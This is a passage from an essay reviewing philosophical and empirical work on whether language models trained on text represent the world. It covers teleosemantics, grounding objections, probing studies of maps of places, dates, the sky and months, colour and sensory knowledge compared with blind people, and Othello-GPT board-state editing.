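Suppose that after "ramipril often causes a dry" a model gives "cough" a probability of 0.6, "mouth" 0.3 and "throat" 0.1 (the figures are invented). If the text continues with "cough", the slopes of the loss with respect to the three words' scores are −0.4, 0.3 and 0.1. Training moves against the slope, so it raises the score for "cough" and lowers the other two. Training on a sentence about coughing therefore also changes what the model predicts about dry mouths.

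This corrects the metaphor more than it corrects the two conditions. Neither condition requires a state to be a single item, and training can select a pattern spread over thousands of numbers. But it is then harder to tell which pattern training selected, and for what. Rhee's best evidence comes from Anthropic, whose researchers found a pattern associated with the Golden Gate Bridge in the model Claude 3 Sonnet. When they amplified it, the model kept mentioning the bridge. The model clearly uses this pattern, but the experiment can't show whether the pattern is about the bridge or about how people write about the bridge.

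### A map of Earth on Mars

Critics of Coelho Mollo and Millière also ask whether a model can get its connection to the world entirely through people. Harnad (2023), in *Vector Grounding?*, replied to an early version of their paper that grounding "cannot be indirect all the way down". He says blind people learn a great deal about colour from sighted people, but understand what they hear because their own experience has grounded enough other words. The chain from ramipril to the model also starts with direct experience, that of the patients who coughed. Harnad's objection is therefore that the system using the words must itself have direct experience, which the two conditions don't require.

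Cojocariu's reason for the demand is that grounding is something organisms achieve, not a property that representations acquire. A cat stalking a mouse is connected to the mouse without any words. A child has seen, stroked and been scratched by cats before she learns the word "cat", which then attaches to a connection she already has. He thinks teleosemantics redescribes such connections but doesn't create them. It works for frogs because the same animal needs to eat and has cells that respond to the fly, and those cells stop firing if the fly goes away. A model has only "causal ancestry", because coughing patients are somewhere in the history of its parameters but no cough affects it now. *The Presupposition Problem in Representation Genesis* (2026) likewise argues that teleosemantics explains what a state represents only within a system already organised to use such states.

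Cojocariu imagines settlers who take a language model to Mars. Their language changes with their lives, and "outside" comes to mean a deadly near-vacuum. The model still recommends stepping outside for fresh air, and will until someone trains it on the settlers' writing. He concludes that the model is a map of Earth, "connected to nothing underfoot".

But a map of Earth is still a map of Earth on Mars. The advice is dangerously wrong there because it is about going out into breathable air, and a string about nothing couldn't be wrong in that way. Teleosemantics can easily describe the state behind the advice as performing its old function in surroundings that no longer suit it, like the frog's cells when a pellet rolls by. Cojocariu also says nobody would claim that a photograph of a cat refers to the cat, but border guards rely on passport photographs being of particular people. His example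 is better evidence about reliance than about reference. If doctors discover a new side effect after a model's training ends, the model doesn't change, and a patient who asks about it gets the old answer unless the new finding reaches the model some other way.

The remaining disagreement is over whether reference requires present contact with the world or whether such contact is only one way of getting it. Cojocariu holds that no test in language could distinguish a grounded system from an ungrounded one that had mastered language well enough. If he is right, his kind of grounding can't explain why one text-only model answers questions about drugs better than another.

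### Contents that match no human concept

Coelho Mollo and Millière's post suggests that a model's states might track real features of the world that people have no concept for, because training puts pressures on the model that no animal has faced. Their paper only hinted at this possibility. For instance, a state that promotes the word "cough" might track some mixture of a drug's chemistry, the drug's age and the kind of patient who takes it. Tracking this mixture could help with prediction and be rewarded in post-training, even if the mixture matched nothing in a pharmacology textbook.

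This would complicate their claim that a model's sentences get their meaning from the states that produce them. If the state behind "cough" tracks that mixture, "ramipril can cause a cough" would seem to be about the mixture, although every reader takes it to be about coughing. An externalist can say that the word keeps its public meaning whatever state produced it. But then the word and the state are about different things, and the model could write a true sentence about ramipril while its internal state misrepresented the drug.

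They also wonder whether theories designed for animals suit neural networks, and which part of a system has the content when a language model works with a search tool, a memory and other programs. They say any theory that replaces theirs should distinguish content from mere correlation, explain error, identify the states that carry content and help predict what happens when researchers alter those states.

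## How word statistics can carry a map of the world

Søgaard's answer to the permutation argument, Piantadosi and Hill's account of conceptual roles, and Coelho Mollo and Millière's compression argument all depend on the factual claim that a model trained on text acquires a structure matching that of what the text describes. In *Symbols and grounding in large language models*, Pavlick (2023) argued that experiments should decide whether this happens. She thinks test scores can't decide it, because they reveal little about the representations behind the answers, and that researchers should instead compare a model's representations with those of a grounded system, one that has had contact with the things in question. If every concept and relation in one had a counterpart in the other, the model could in principle carry out any computation that the grounded system could, with the same result.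 Pavlick adds that researchers would still have to show that it does.

### Finding south in a grid of zeros

Patel and Pavlick (2022), in *Mapping Language Models to Grounded Conceptual Spaces*, tested language models on compass directions. They showed the directions in text grids of up to eight rows and columns, with a 1 in one cell and a 0 in every other. A 1 in the top right-hand corner stood for "northeast". In the harder version of the test, the prompt gave labelled grids for one part of the compass, such as north, east and northeast, and the model had to name a direction from another part, such as southwest. Pavlick compares the test to being lost in the woods. Once somebody points out north and east, a walker can work out south and west, provided she already knows how the four directions are related.

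The models' training data might have included grids like these from the web, so Patel and Pavlick added two controls. In rotated worlds, they turned all the direction labels together by 90, 180 or 270 degrees, so that "north" might mean right and "south" left. A model that had memorised where north goes on a page should do worse in these worlds, but one that relies on how directions are related should do as well as before. In scrambled worlds, they assigned the labels at random, which destroys those relations and should make any model fail.

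GPT-3 named the new direction correctly 30% of the time in ordinary worlds, 29% in rotated worlds and 8% in scrambled ones. Guessing among the eight directions would be right about 13% of the time. The correct direction was among GPT-3's three most likely answers 60%, 61% and 9% of the time, respectively. Four smaller GPT-2 models did little better than guessing on their first answers. Patel and Pavlick found the same pattern with words such as "left" and "top", and with colours.

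An accuracy of 30% is poor, especially with scoring generous enough to accept "red" for "deep tuscan red". But the scoring was equally generous in the scrambled worlds, so it can't explain the gap between 29% and 8%. GPT-3 had evidently learned from text how directions are related. A larger reservation, which Patel and Pavlick share, is that their worlds are also made of text. GPT-3 matched the relations among some words to the relations among some digits, and nobody tested it in a physical setting.

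The rotated worlds also illustrate Putnam's argument. The relations between the direction words fit a turned compass as well as a normal one, and only the labelled examples determine which way north is. Louwerse (2026), in *Minimal symbol grounding through language statistics*, measured how much a few such examples help to tell pleasant words from unpleasant ones. He took 15 words rated extremely pleasant, like "vacation", and 15 rated extremely unpleasant, like "maggot". Word embeddings show which of these words are alike, but not which group is the pleasant one, so at first the uncertainty is one bit per word. Louwerse then labelled two randomly chosen words and gave every other word the label of the nearer one. The average uncertainty fell to 0.67 bits, compared with about 0.93 if the embeddings had been no help.

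With nearly 12,800 words, many of them neither very pleasant nor very unpleasant, the benefit was much smaller and didn't peak until about 15% of the words had labels. A few labeled words help more when the structure is clear-cut than they do in an ordinary vocabulary.

### Reading a map out of a model

Patel and Pavlick tested what models wrote. Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, looked for a map inside them. They ran the names of tens of thousands of places through Meta's Llama-2 models, which had learned only by predicting text, and recorded the model's internal state at the last token of each name. In the largest model this state is a list of 8,192 numbers. They then trained a probe, which gives each number a weight and adds up the results:

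estimated latitude = w₁a₁ + w₂a₂ + … + w₈₁₉₂a₈₁₉₂

The a's are the numbers in the model's state and the w's are the weights. Training chooses the weights that bring the estimates closest to the true latitudes of some of the places, with a penalty for large weights. Gurnee and Tegmark then tested the probe on places it had not been trained on. They did the same for longitude and for the dates of historical figures, works of art and news headlines.

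They scored the estimates with R², which is 1 if every estimate is right and 0 if the probe does no better than always guessing the average. For places around the world, the largest model reached 0.91. A more flexible probe, itself a small neural network, was hardly more accurate, so the information was available in a simple form. *More than Correlation* (2023) also decoded city coordinates from the models DeBERTa-v2 and GPT-Neo.

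A probe with thousands of weights can, however, produce a map that the model doesn't contain. Suppose a model's states record only which country a town is in. The probe could then learn to add 47 degrees of latitude for "in France" and 36 for "in Japan", placing every town at the centre of its country. The score would be high, but the geography would come from the coordinates the researchers supplied.

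Gurnee and Tegmark therefore trained further probes with a whole country left out, and checked where these put its towns. They measured the proximity error. For a given town, this is the share of all places whose estimated positions lie closer to the town's true position than the town's own estimate does. Random guessing gives 0.5. For the other kinds of name they left out a state, a New York borough, a century, a decade or a year. The largest model's results were:

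| What the probe estimated | Names | R² | Proximity error | Proximity error, whole block left out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Position of places in the world | 39,585 | 0.911 | 0.071 | 0.164 |
| Position of places in the US | 29,997 | 0.864 | 0.121 | 0.188 |
| Position of places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.359 | 0.262 | 0.433 |
| Death year of historical figures | 37,539 | 0.835 | 0.115 | 0.119 |
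| Release date of songs, films and books | 31,321 | 0.885 | 0.105 | 0.122 |
| Date of news headlines | 28,389 | 0.746 | 0.182 | 0.200 |

The error for dates barely rose. For countries it more than doubled, though it stayed far below the error from guessing. The probes tended to put a country left out of their training in the right direction from the others but in the wrong spot. Gurnee and Tegmark call this weak evidence that the model has a map in its own coordinates, and that the probe memorises how to convert them into ours. They concede that the model might instead have a hierarchy of labels that cuts across countries, such as labels for regions or continents. In New York, where most of the names are obscure, hardly any map remained when a borough was left out.

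### The night sky

In *Sky sphere representation in language models*, Berdnikov and Liokumovich (2026) looked for a map with a more distinctive shape, the sphere of the sky. They took 188 objects: 85 bright stars, the 88 official constellations, and 15 galaxies, nebulae and star clusters. They put each name into 25 unfinished sentences about what lies near it in the sky, none of which mentioned coordinates, and ran these through seven open models. They reduced each internal state to eight numbers, its values along the eight directions in which the states varied most. Using 187 of the objects, they fitted these numbers to positions on a sphere, then predicted the position of the object left out.

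In six of the seven models, the median error at the best layer was between 12 and 21 degrees, compared with 90 degrees for random guesses. A typical constellation has a radius of 10 to 15 degrees, so the estimates were often off by about one constellation.

Astronomers record a star's position with two numbers that work like latitude and longitude. Berdnikov and Liokumovich could test whether models had simply absorbed these numbers from catalogues, because the one like longitude runs up to 360 degrees and starts again at zero. On a flat chart, neighbouring stars on either side of that line sit at opposite edges. The distances between the models' states followed the sphere of the sky and showed no trace of this jump. They also didn't consistently reflect how far the stars are from Earth, so the map is of the sky as people on the ground see and describe it.

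Leaving out one object at a time is an easier test than leaving out a country. When Betelgeuse is missing, the fit can still use Rigel and Orion itself, though with only eight numbers it can memorise little about neighbourhoods. The map also nearly vanished from those eight directions when the sentences were about something else, such as who first observed the object, which is more puzzling. When asked for coordinates, the models that can reason before answering placed most of the stars and other single objects within one degree, which is far more accurate than the map would allow. The seventh model, OpenAI's gpt-oss-120b, showed little sign of the map but placed over 70% of the objects within a degree, so its knowledge of the sky must be stored in some other way.

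### Why the months form a circle

Karkada and colleagues explain how text can give rise to such maps, and the months of the year are their simplest case. They start from a table much like the table of pointwise mutual information, which records how much more often two words occur together than chance predicts. Suppose that the entry for two months depends only on the interval between them, so that March goes with April exactly as strongly as October goes with November. January's row might then read as follows (the figures are invented):

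0.3, 0.2, 0.1, 0, −0.1, −0.2, −0.3, −0.2, −0.1, 0, 0.1, 0.2

In January's row, the entry is 0.3 for January itself, 0.2 for February and −0.3 for July, and it rises back to 0.2 by December. Each later row is the row above it shifted one place to the right, with the last number moved to the front. Mathematicians call such a table circulant.

An embedding compresses the table by keeping its main patterns, and in a circulant table the patterns are waves. Number the months from 0 to 11 and give month m the value cos(30° × m), which rises and falls once a year. Now multiply each entry in a month's row by the value of the month in that column, and add up the twelve products. The sum is always the month's own value times a fixed number λ:

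Σₙ C(m − n) cos(30° × n) = λ cos(30° × m), where λ = Σ_d C(d) cos(30° × d)

Here C(d) is the entry for two months that are d months apart. The equation holds because a month's row treats earlier and later months alike, so the terms that would shift the wave forwards or backwards cancel. A sine wave gives the same λ, about 1.49 with these figures. Waves that repeat three or five times a year have a λ of only 0.20 or 0.11, and the remaining patterns have none. Compression keeps the patterns with the largest λ, which leaves the yearly cosine and sine, and the embedding of month m becomes:

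(0.5 × cos(30° × m), 0.5 × sin(30° × m))

These twelve points lie on a circle in calendar order, and they nearly reproduce the table. If we multiply the matching coordinates of two months and add the products, we get 0.25 for a month with itself, then 0.22, 0.12 and 0 for gaps of one, two and three months. The corresponding values in the table are 0.3, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.

Karkada and colleagues found the circle in word embeddings trained on Wikipedia and in the internal states of language models, along with the small ripples that the faster waves add. Their theory predicts an open curve for years, because years don't wrap round, and they found that too. *Probing for Representation Manifolds in Superposition* (2026) reanalysed Gurnee and Tegmark's data with a probe that can follow curves, and found a curve for release dates in the smallest Llama-2 model.

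For places, the main patterns are waves that rise and fall gradually across the map. A linear probe can add these waves together to approximate latitude, which increases steadily from south to north. For evenly spaced places, Karkada and colleagues prove a bound on the probe's squared error that eventually halves each time the number of components available to the probe quadruples. We should therefore expect maps like Gurnee and Tegmark's if writers tend to mention nearby places together.

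### Taking the months apart

Karkada and colleagues then blanked out the 144 entries in the Wikipedia table that pair months with months, as if no passage had ever named two months. The circle remained, with the months in the right order. (They left out "May", which is also a verb.) The embeddings also very nearly reproduced the missing entries.

They did so because many other words depend on the time of year. "Ski" turns up with "December" more than with "August", and "beach" and "hurricane" do the opposite. December and January therefore have similar rows even if no writer mentions them together, like "fever" and "pyrexia" in the earlier table. Karkada and colleagues treat the season as a hidden variable t, which the text needn't name but which affects how often many words occur. If word i is most common at time tᵢ, its probability at time t is:

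P(i | t) = P(i) × (1 + g(t − tᵢ))

The function g is largest at zero and falls off on either side. If the words are otherwise independent, averaging over the year gives:

P(i, j) / (P(i) × P(j)) = 1 + K(tᵢ − tⱼ)

K depends only on how far apart the two words' peak times are, so the regularity we assumed for the months holds for every seasonal word, and the yearly wave appears in all their rows. The table covers 25,000 words and has 625 million entries, so losing 144 of them barely changes the wave. A handful of strongly seasonal words was enough to restore the order of the months, but the number words from "one" to "seventeen", which have no season, didn't restore it.

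### Statistics of what?

Gurnee and Tegmark present their maps as evidence that models learn more than "superficial statistics". Karkada and colleagues' result weakens that argument, because it shows that counts of which words occur together, which are among the simplest statistics of a text, are enough to produce a map. A sceptic can fairly say that finding a map in a model doesn't show that the model has learned more than statistics.

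But the same result also shows that a model's structure can come only from statistics and still reflect the world. The months form a circle in the embeddings because the Earth goes round the Sun, snow falls only in some months, and people write about skiing when they can ski. If Australians had written all of Wikipedia, "beach" would be associated with "January". The result provides the mathematics for Julian Michael's point about traces.

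Researchers recovered rough geographic maps from word counts before today's language models existed, as *Spatial representations without spatial computations* (Gatti et al., 2022) notes. Word statistics can also carry a map of a fictional place. Louwerse cites his own 2012 work, which extracted the layout of Middle-earth from *The Lord of the Rings*. The book's word statistics reflect that layout because Tolkien had a map and his characters walked across it. A map in the statistics therefore shows that something with that layout shaped the text, but we need other evidence to know whether it was a real place or a novelist's map.

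### Having a map and using it

A probe shows that information is present in a model's states, but Gurnee and Tegmark stress that the model may not use it. Van Duijn and colleagues call a decodable map a world model in the weak sense. A world model in their strong sense must also be coherent, affect what the system does and carry over to new situations. A decodable map could go unused, since Rofin, Naghiyev and Hahn (2026) show in *Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* how training can produce features that don't help predict the next token.

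Gurnee and Tegmark found some evidence that the model uses its information about dates. One neuron in their smallest Llama-2 model responds to when a work came out. They gave the model the title and creator of a famous song, film or book, followed by "was written in 19", and fixed the neuron's activation at different levels. In all three cases, this alone could change the decade that the model predicted. They compared the neuron with nine others from the same layer. But the test covers only one neuron and three works, and a neuron that simply made certain digits more likely would have the same effect.

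A better test of whether a model uses its map would be to move a city. Researchers could shift the model's state for Lyon along the directions a probe uses to predict latitude and longitude, until the probe's prediction falls in northern Norway. They would then ask questions not used to train the probe, such as how far Lyon is from Oslo, how long Lyon's days are in December and which way one would travel from Lyon to Marseille. The answers should all change to suit the new position if the model uses the map, and stay the same if it doesn't. An equally large shift in a random direction shouldn't change them in either case. Moving Lyon to the coast of Brittany, which is also in France, would check that the first shift hadn't just swapped "in France" for "in Norway".

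Researchers could also test a model on pairs of places whose distance doesn't match how often they are mentioned together. London and New York appear together far more often than their distance would suggest, while two neighboring villages on either side of a border may hardly ever do so. With enough such pairs, researchers could see whether the model's map and its answers follow the distances or the word counts.

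These experiments matter only to some theories of reference. A model that passed both tests would come close to meeting Williams's conditions, but the result wouldn't matter to externalists or to Harnad, who look for reference elsewhere. The permutation argument would still apply to the map on its own. The circle of months looks the same if the calendar runs backwards, and Gurnee and Tegmark's probes needed the true coordinates of thousands of places to orient the model's map correctly.

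## What text leaves out about colour, touch and smell

People learn much of their geography from books and maps, so text unsurprisingly contains a good deal of it. But they learn what red looks like, or how wet wool smells, through their senses. If meaning requires sensorimotor grounding, as Harnad holds, text should fall short most clearly on this sensory knowledge. People born blind provide a human comparison, because they must have learned most of what they know about colour through language.

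### What people born blind know

The English philosopher John Locke reasoned that a blind man might learn to call marigolds yellow and still think "yellow" described their texture. In *Knowledge of animal appearance among sighted and blind adults*, Kim, Elli and Bedny (2019) asked 20 blind and 20 sighted adults to sort cards with the names of 30 animals into piles by shape, by skin texture and by colour.

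For each pair of animals, the researchers worked out what share of a group had put both in the same pile. This gives a similarity table for each group, and much of the research on models also compares two such tables. Four animals are enough to show the method (the figures are invented):

| Pair, sorted by colour | Sighted | Blind | Rank, sighted | Rank, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| swan, polar bear | 0.95 | 0.30 | 1 | 3 |
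| crow, panther | 0.90 | 0.25 | 2 | 4 |
| swan, crow | 0.10 | 0.40 | 3 | 1 |
| polar bear, panther | 0.08 | 0.35 | 4 | 2 |
| crow, polar bear | 0.05 | 0.10 | 5 | 5 |
| swan, panther | 0.02 | 0.05 | 6 | 6 |

The sighted group puts white with white and black with black, while the blind group leans towards putting birds with birds and mammals with mammals. If d is the difference between a pair's two ranks and n is the number of pairs, Spearman's rank correlation is:

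ρ = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

Here Σd² is 16 and n is 6, so ρ is about 0.54. It would be 1 if both groups ranked the pairs in the same order, and around 0 if the orders were unrelated. With 30 animals there are 435 pairs. To test whether the match could be due to chance, the researchers shuffled the animals in one table a thousand times and counted how often the shuffled table matched the other table as well as the original did.

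The blind and sighted groups' sortings of animals correlated at 0.81 for shape, 0.77 for texture and only 0.35 for colour. Sighted people made piles of white, pink and grey animals, but the blind group did not. Yet colour was the easiest of the three for sighted people to put into words. Two words picked at random from their descriptions of an animal's pile matched 47% of the time for colour, 17% for texture and 11% for shape. If blind people mainly remembered what others had told them, they should have done best on colour. Kim and colleagues conclude that blind people infer appearance from what kind of animal something is and how it lives. A bat is a mammal, so it probably has fur, and it flies, so it is probably shaped like a bird. They can't infer in the same way that a polar bear is white from knowing that it is a bear.

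*Blind and sighted people understand colour similarly* (Barratt, 2021) describes a later study from the same laboratory, in which only half of the blind participants said that bananas are yellow. But both blind and sighted participants expected two strawberries, or two stop signs, to have the same colour, and thought this less likely of two books. The two groups also made similar judgements about objects from an imaginary island, such as a green gem used for power, which nobody could have described to them before. Locke accepted that blind people could learn isolated facts about colour but doubted that they could understand it. The blind participants in this study understood fairly well why things have the colours they do, even though they often didn't know the facts.

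### A model with the opposite strengths

In *Learning visual appearance from language is mediated by causal intuitive theories* (2025), Hauptman, Keil and colleagues asked blind people, sighted people and GPT-4 how many colours various objects, such as a fairy-tale book or an instruction manual, were likely to have. Blind participants' answers correlated with the average answers of a sighted group at 0.59, compared with 0.72 for other sighted people. Blind participants often reasoned from the maker's purpose, such as catching a child's eye. GPT-4 also gave more colours to objects whose function benefits from them, but its answers correlated with individual people's at only about 0.50, and it gave scrapbooking tape far more colours than any other object. It justified its answer about manuals with the phrase "most I've seen", which comes naturally to the sighted people whose writing it learned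 from.

GPT-4 is much better than blind people at arbitrary facts about animal colours. It answers "brown" for aardvarks and "pink" for axolotls. Ostarek, Van Paridon and Montero-Melis (2019), in *Sighted people's language is not helpful for blind individuals' acquisition*, argue that language doesn't help blind people learn typical animal colours. That may be true for the amount of language one person hears. Xie and Alanwar (2026), in *Where Should Language Sit in a Multimodal Model?*, put this at 30 to 400 million words by the age of 20, at least a thousand times less than a large model's training text. Smaller models can get colours wrong because people tend to mention a colour when it is unusual. Hauptman and colleagues cite a study in which some smaller models called bananas green.

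Hauptman and colleagues describe the GPT-4 model they used as trained only on text, but other researchers say GPT-4 also learned from images. Its knowledge of axolotls is therefore weaker evidence than it seems of what a model can learn from text alone, although facts of this sort are easy to find in writing.

### Looking for the colour space inside a model

In 2021, Mostafa Abdou and colleagues found that the arrangement of colour terms in text-trained models resembled that of the colours in human perception. This was an early sign that text carries some perceptual structure. *Probing the Geometry of Color Representations in Multilingual Language Models* (Loyola, Marrese-Taylor and Hoyos-Idrobo, 2026) reports less encouraging results. It compares models' internal states with CIE-LAB, a standard system that gives each colour three coordinates so that the distance between two colours roughly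 matches how different they look.

Researchers ran thousands of colour descriptions through five text-only models and a sixth that also takes images. At each layer, they measured how similar the model's states were for different descriptions and compared this with how similar the colours looked. A score of 1 meant that the two patterns of similarity were identical, and a score of about 0 meant that they were unrelated. Most scores were between 0 and 0.2. On the two large sets of descriptions, scores peaked in the first few layers and had dropped by about 80% at the last. Descriptions with a basic colour word, such as "bright red", reached 0.31 to 0.41, while others, such as "dull teal", stayed at or below 0.10.

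Yet a probe that read the state of one model, Mistral-7B, at layer 6 could distinguish warm colours from cool ones 96.7% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. The two results are compatible because a probe can pick out the few numbers that carry colour and ignore the rest, while every number in the state affects the similarity table, including those that track grammar or associations. A low score therefore shows that colour doesn't dominate the model's states, but doesn't establish how much the model knows about colour. The probe's task was also easy, since "red" or "blue" in a description usually reveals the answer.

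The early peak also needs careful interpretation. In three of the models, it came at layer 0 when the researchers used small samples of English descriptions. At layer 0 the model hasn't yet combined the words, so the state for a description is just the average of its tokens' embeddings. "Dark green" and "light green" have similar states partly because they share a word. The late decline may reflect the last layers' role in preparing the next token, which often has nothing to do with the exact shade. Loyola and colleagues say that alignment with perceived colour predicts how well probes do on colour tasks, but only 15 of their 120 correlations were statistically significant.

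Even a sighted person couldn't recover the shade from some of the descriptions, such as the colour name "sand love", so CIE-LAB is a harsh standard for what a reader should get from words. It is more informative to compare models with sighted people who know only the same descriptions.

### Ratings of touch, taste and smell

In *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*, Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025) asked four models to rate about 4,400 words on 18 scales, and compared the answers with people's. Six scales covered how much people experience a thing through each sense, including sensations inside the body, and five covered actions with the legs, hands, mouth, head and torso. The other seven, such as how pleasant or how concrete a word is, weren't about a particular sense or part of the body.

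Xu and colleagues counted a match when a model agreed with individual people at least about as well as people agreed with one another. The two text-only models, GPT-3.5 and PaLM, matched people in 6 of 14 cases on the seven general scales and in none of 22 on the eleven sensory and bodily scales. GPT-4, which the researchers describe as also trained on images, matched people on all seven general scales and on six of the sensory and bodily ones. GPT-3.5 fell furthest behind on taste and smell.

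Most languages have few words for smells. English speakers usually name the source, as in "it smells like bananas". Xie and Alanwar describe an exception, the Jahai of Malaysia, who have about a dozen abstract words for odours and name odours as consistently as colours. How much text leaves out therefore depends partly on what its writers have words for.

These models are old, and newer ones do better. In *The Grounding Gap*, Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou (2026) asked 21 models to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, touch, and taste or smell. The best model's ratings correlated with people's at 0.76, compared with an estimated 0.89 between groups of people, and larger models did better. The leading models now also learn from images, so this doesn't show what text alone can achieve. *Contextualized sensorimotor norms* (2026) mentions a study in which further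 training on some of the human ratings substantially improved models' sensory ratings. One explanation is that the models already had much of the information and needed to learn how people use the scale.

The gap was far larger when Chlapanis and colleagues asked for whatever came to mind about abstract words such as "justice". They sorted the answers into types, such as feelings, sensory experiences and verbal associations, and compared how often each type came up for each word. No model correlated with people above 0.37, whereas two groups of people would reach about 0.97. Models gave more verbal associations and fewer feelings than people did. Similarly, blind people can know facts about colour without using them unprompted. *Haptic Compensation in Blind People's Conceptual Representations* describes a study in which most blind participants could name the colours of fruit and vegetables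 but didn't use colour when sorting them.

### Do text and images lead to the same place?

In 2024, Minyoung Huh and colleagues proposed that as models become more capable, they organise information in increasingly similar ways, even when they are trained on different kinds of data. They called this the Platonic representation hypothesis, and argued that text and images both reflect the same underlying reality. If they are right, a text-only model could organise information in much the same way as a model trained on images.

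Their measure compares neighbourhoods. For each of n captioned pictures, we find the k captions nearest to its caption in the language model and the k pictures nearest to it in the image model, and count how many items the two lists share:

alignment = (1/n) Σᵢ (number of shared neighbours of item i) / k

If four of each item's ten nearest neighbours match, the score is 0.4. With 1,024 items, chance would give about 0.01. The score depends only on these neighbours. Researchers also have to know which caption belongs to which picture to calculate it, so a good score isn't enough to answer Putnam's permutation argument.

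In *Words That Make Language Models Perceive*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2025) gave captions to Qwen3, a text-only model, and told it to imagine seeing or hearing what each caption described. Telling it to see moved its internal states, as it wrote its continuation, closer to those of an image model and further from those of an audio model. Telling it to hear did the reverse. Given the caption "Nasi goreng Pattaya" without either prompt, Qwen3 wrote about where the dish is popular, and one of the caption's nearest neighbours was a Sri Lankan lizard. When told to see it, the model wrote about fried rice and omelette, and the nearest neighbours were other foods.

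The effect depended on the model writing a continuation. When it only read the caption, the cue made the match worse. Removing sensory words from the continuation also lowered the score, as did adding random visual words to the captions, so the details had to suit the scene. In a related test, Qwen3 answered yes-or-no questions about pictures from captions alone, and an instruction to imagine seeing the scene raised its score from 64.8% to 67.1%. The model evidently has a good deal of information about how things look that doesn't show in its internal states until a prompt draws it out. This weakens any conclusion from low alignment scores like Loyola and colleagues', which came from models that only read the descriptions. Still, the prompt adds no new perception and only draws on what people have put into words.

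In a later test of convergence, *Alignment among Language, Vision and Action Representations*, Milano and Nolfi (2026) trained a simulated agent to follow instructions such as "pick up the blue key" on a small grid. The agent's internal states for the instructions lined up well with those of several large language models, scoring 0.70 to 0.73 on a measure that considers the 15 nearest candidates. They agreed much less with those of CLIP, which learned from images and captions, and this weakens the case that contact with the same world explains the convergence. The test also used only 108 instructions, built from six action phrases, three objects and six colours. Any system that distinguishes these parts will tend to arrange the instructions in a similar way, and all the agent needed to know about blue was that it differs from the other five colours.

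### Missing meaning or missing acquaintance

All these measures compare relations, and two people can agree on every relation among colours even if only one of them has ever seen any. *Consensus Paper* gives the example of someone blind from birth who wants to match a shirt to trousers. He may know that red is closer to orange than to green, but this doesn't help him choose. He lacks acquaintance with red, the familiarity that comes from seeing it, so he can't recognise red things by sight. Brain scans also suggest that blind and sighted people can store the same relations differently. According to *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment*, the similarity of colours shows up in visual areas in sighted people and in areas linked to language in blind people.

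When a man born blind says "red", he seems to mean what everyone else does. If he says that his car is red and it is blue, he has said something false about the car. So a person doesn't need to have experienced what a word refers to in order to mean it, at least with colour words. Harnad would reply that the man's other senses have grounded enough of his words. Comparing blind and sighted people can't rule this out, because it shows only that people can do without one sense, and a text-only model has none.

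Some missing detail counts as missing meaning, at least if meaning includes a word's role in reasoning. Someone who doesn't know that swans and polar bears are alike in colour will get some questions wrong even when answering them requires no looking. Large models make few such mistakes about well-known colours. They might make more about textures and smells that everyone knows but hardly anyone describes, such as whether wet clay feels more like soap or cold butter. If a model answered these questions as well as people do, it would still lack direct experience of the things described and the ability to recognise them. Under conceptual role semantics, that ability could also be part of a word's meaning, while externalists would say that the model's words had referred to the right things all along.

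Doctors have many words for what they feel with their hands. "Clammy" skin is cool and damp. "Rebound tenderness" is pain that sharpens when an examiner presses on the abdomen and quickly lets go, and it can be a sign that the abdomen's lining is inflamed. A model can learn both definitions from text. It can also learn that clammy skin with a fast, weak pulse may mean shock, and that rebound tenderness low on the right side raises suspicion of appendicitis. Xu and colleagues' scales for touch and internal sensation come closest to this vocabulary, and GPT-3.5 did badly on both. But those scales measure how strongly people experience a thing through a sense, not what a clinical finding indicates.

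Firsthand experience of a sensation matters most when someone has to decide whether the word for it applies. A colleague who reads "clammy" in a doctor's note can't feel that patient's skin any more than a model can, though she can recall how other patients' skin felt. A patient may type "clammy" when she is merely hot and sweaty. A model can ask whether her skin feels cold, because the difference is easy to put into words. Rebound tenderness is harder to check by asking questions. The patient can say whether the pain came when she pressed or when she let go, but her answer won't show whether she pressed as deeply, or let go as quickly, as an examiner would.

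## Whether models track a situation or rely on shortcuts

Suppose a patient tells a model that ramipril gave her a cough, that she stopped taking it on Monday and that she started losartan on Thursday. If she then asks for a list of her current medicines, the right answer is losartan. The model might give that answer because it has kept track of what she takes, or because it uses a shortcut, such as naming the last drug mentioned. The shortcut would produce the wrong answer if she had also added that her husband takes amlodipine.

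A system that tracks a situation has a world model in the strong sense, meaning that it uses the model to produce its outputs. Gurnee and Tegmark found little evidence that language models use their maps this way. Researchers have mostly tested for this in board games, street plans and simulated planets, where they know the true situation at every step.

### A board the model never saw

In Othello, two players take turns placing discs on a board of 64 squares. Each new disc must trap at least one of the opponent's discs in a straight line between itself and another of the player's own discs, and the trapped discs change colour. Black can open at C5, for example, which traps the white disc on D5 against the black one on E5. The record of the game lists this move only as "C5". It doesn't show that D5 has turned black, or even that the game has colours and a board.

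In *Emergent World Representations*, Li, Hopkins and colleagues (2022) trained a small network, Othello-GPT, to predict the next move in records of Othello games. After training on 20 million games of random legal moves, its top choice was illegal 0.01% of the time, compared with 93% before training. It hadn't simply memorised games. Trained without any of the games that opened at C5, about a quarter of all possible games, it still had an error rate of only 0.02% on the full range of games.

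They then tested whether the state of the board could be read from the network's internal activations. A small neural network used as a probe misread as few as 1.7% of squares, compared with about 26% when the probe was applied to a network with random parameters. Simple linear probes got more than 20% wrong. Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg (2023), in *Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models*, found out why. The linear probes had been trained to classify discs as black or white, but the network represents whether a disc belongs to the current player or the opponent, so that the same rule for legal moves applies on every turn. A linear probe trained to classify squares as "mine", "yours" or "empty" was right up to 99.6% of the time.

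A probe might still read a board that the network never uses. Li and colleagues therefore edited the board:

1. They gave the network the record of a game and paused the computation partway through its layers.
2. They adjusted the internal state until the probe read one disc as the opposite colour, with the rest of the board unchanged.
3. They resumed the computation and repeated the adjustment at each later layer, because those layers also draw on unedited information from earlier moves.
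4. They compared the network's top-ranked moves with the moves that would be legal on the edited board.

The network's moves followed the edit. It averaged 0.12 errors per position, compared with 2.68 without the edit, counting illegal moves it included and legal moves it missed. The method worked just as well for boards that no legal game can produce, with 0.06 errors instead of 2.59. Nanda and colleagues got similar results simply by adding a fixed list of numbers, the direction for "mine" or "yours", to the state at each layer.

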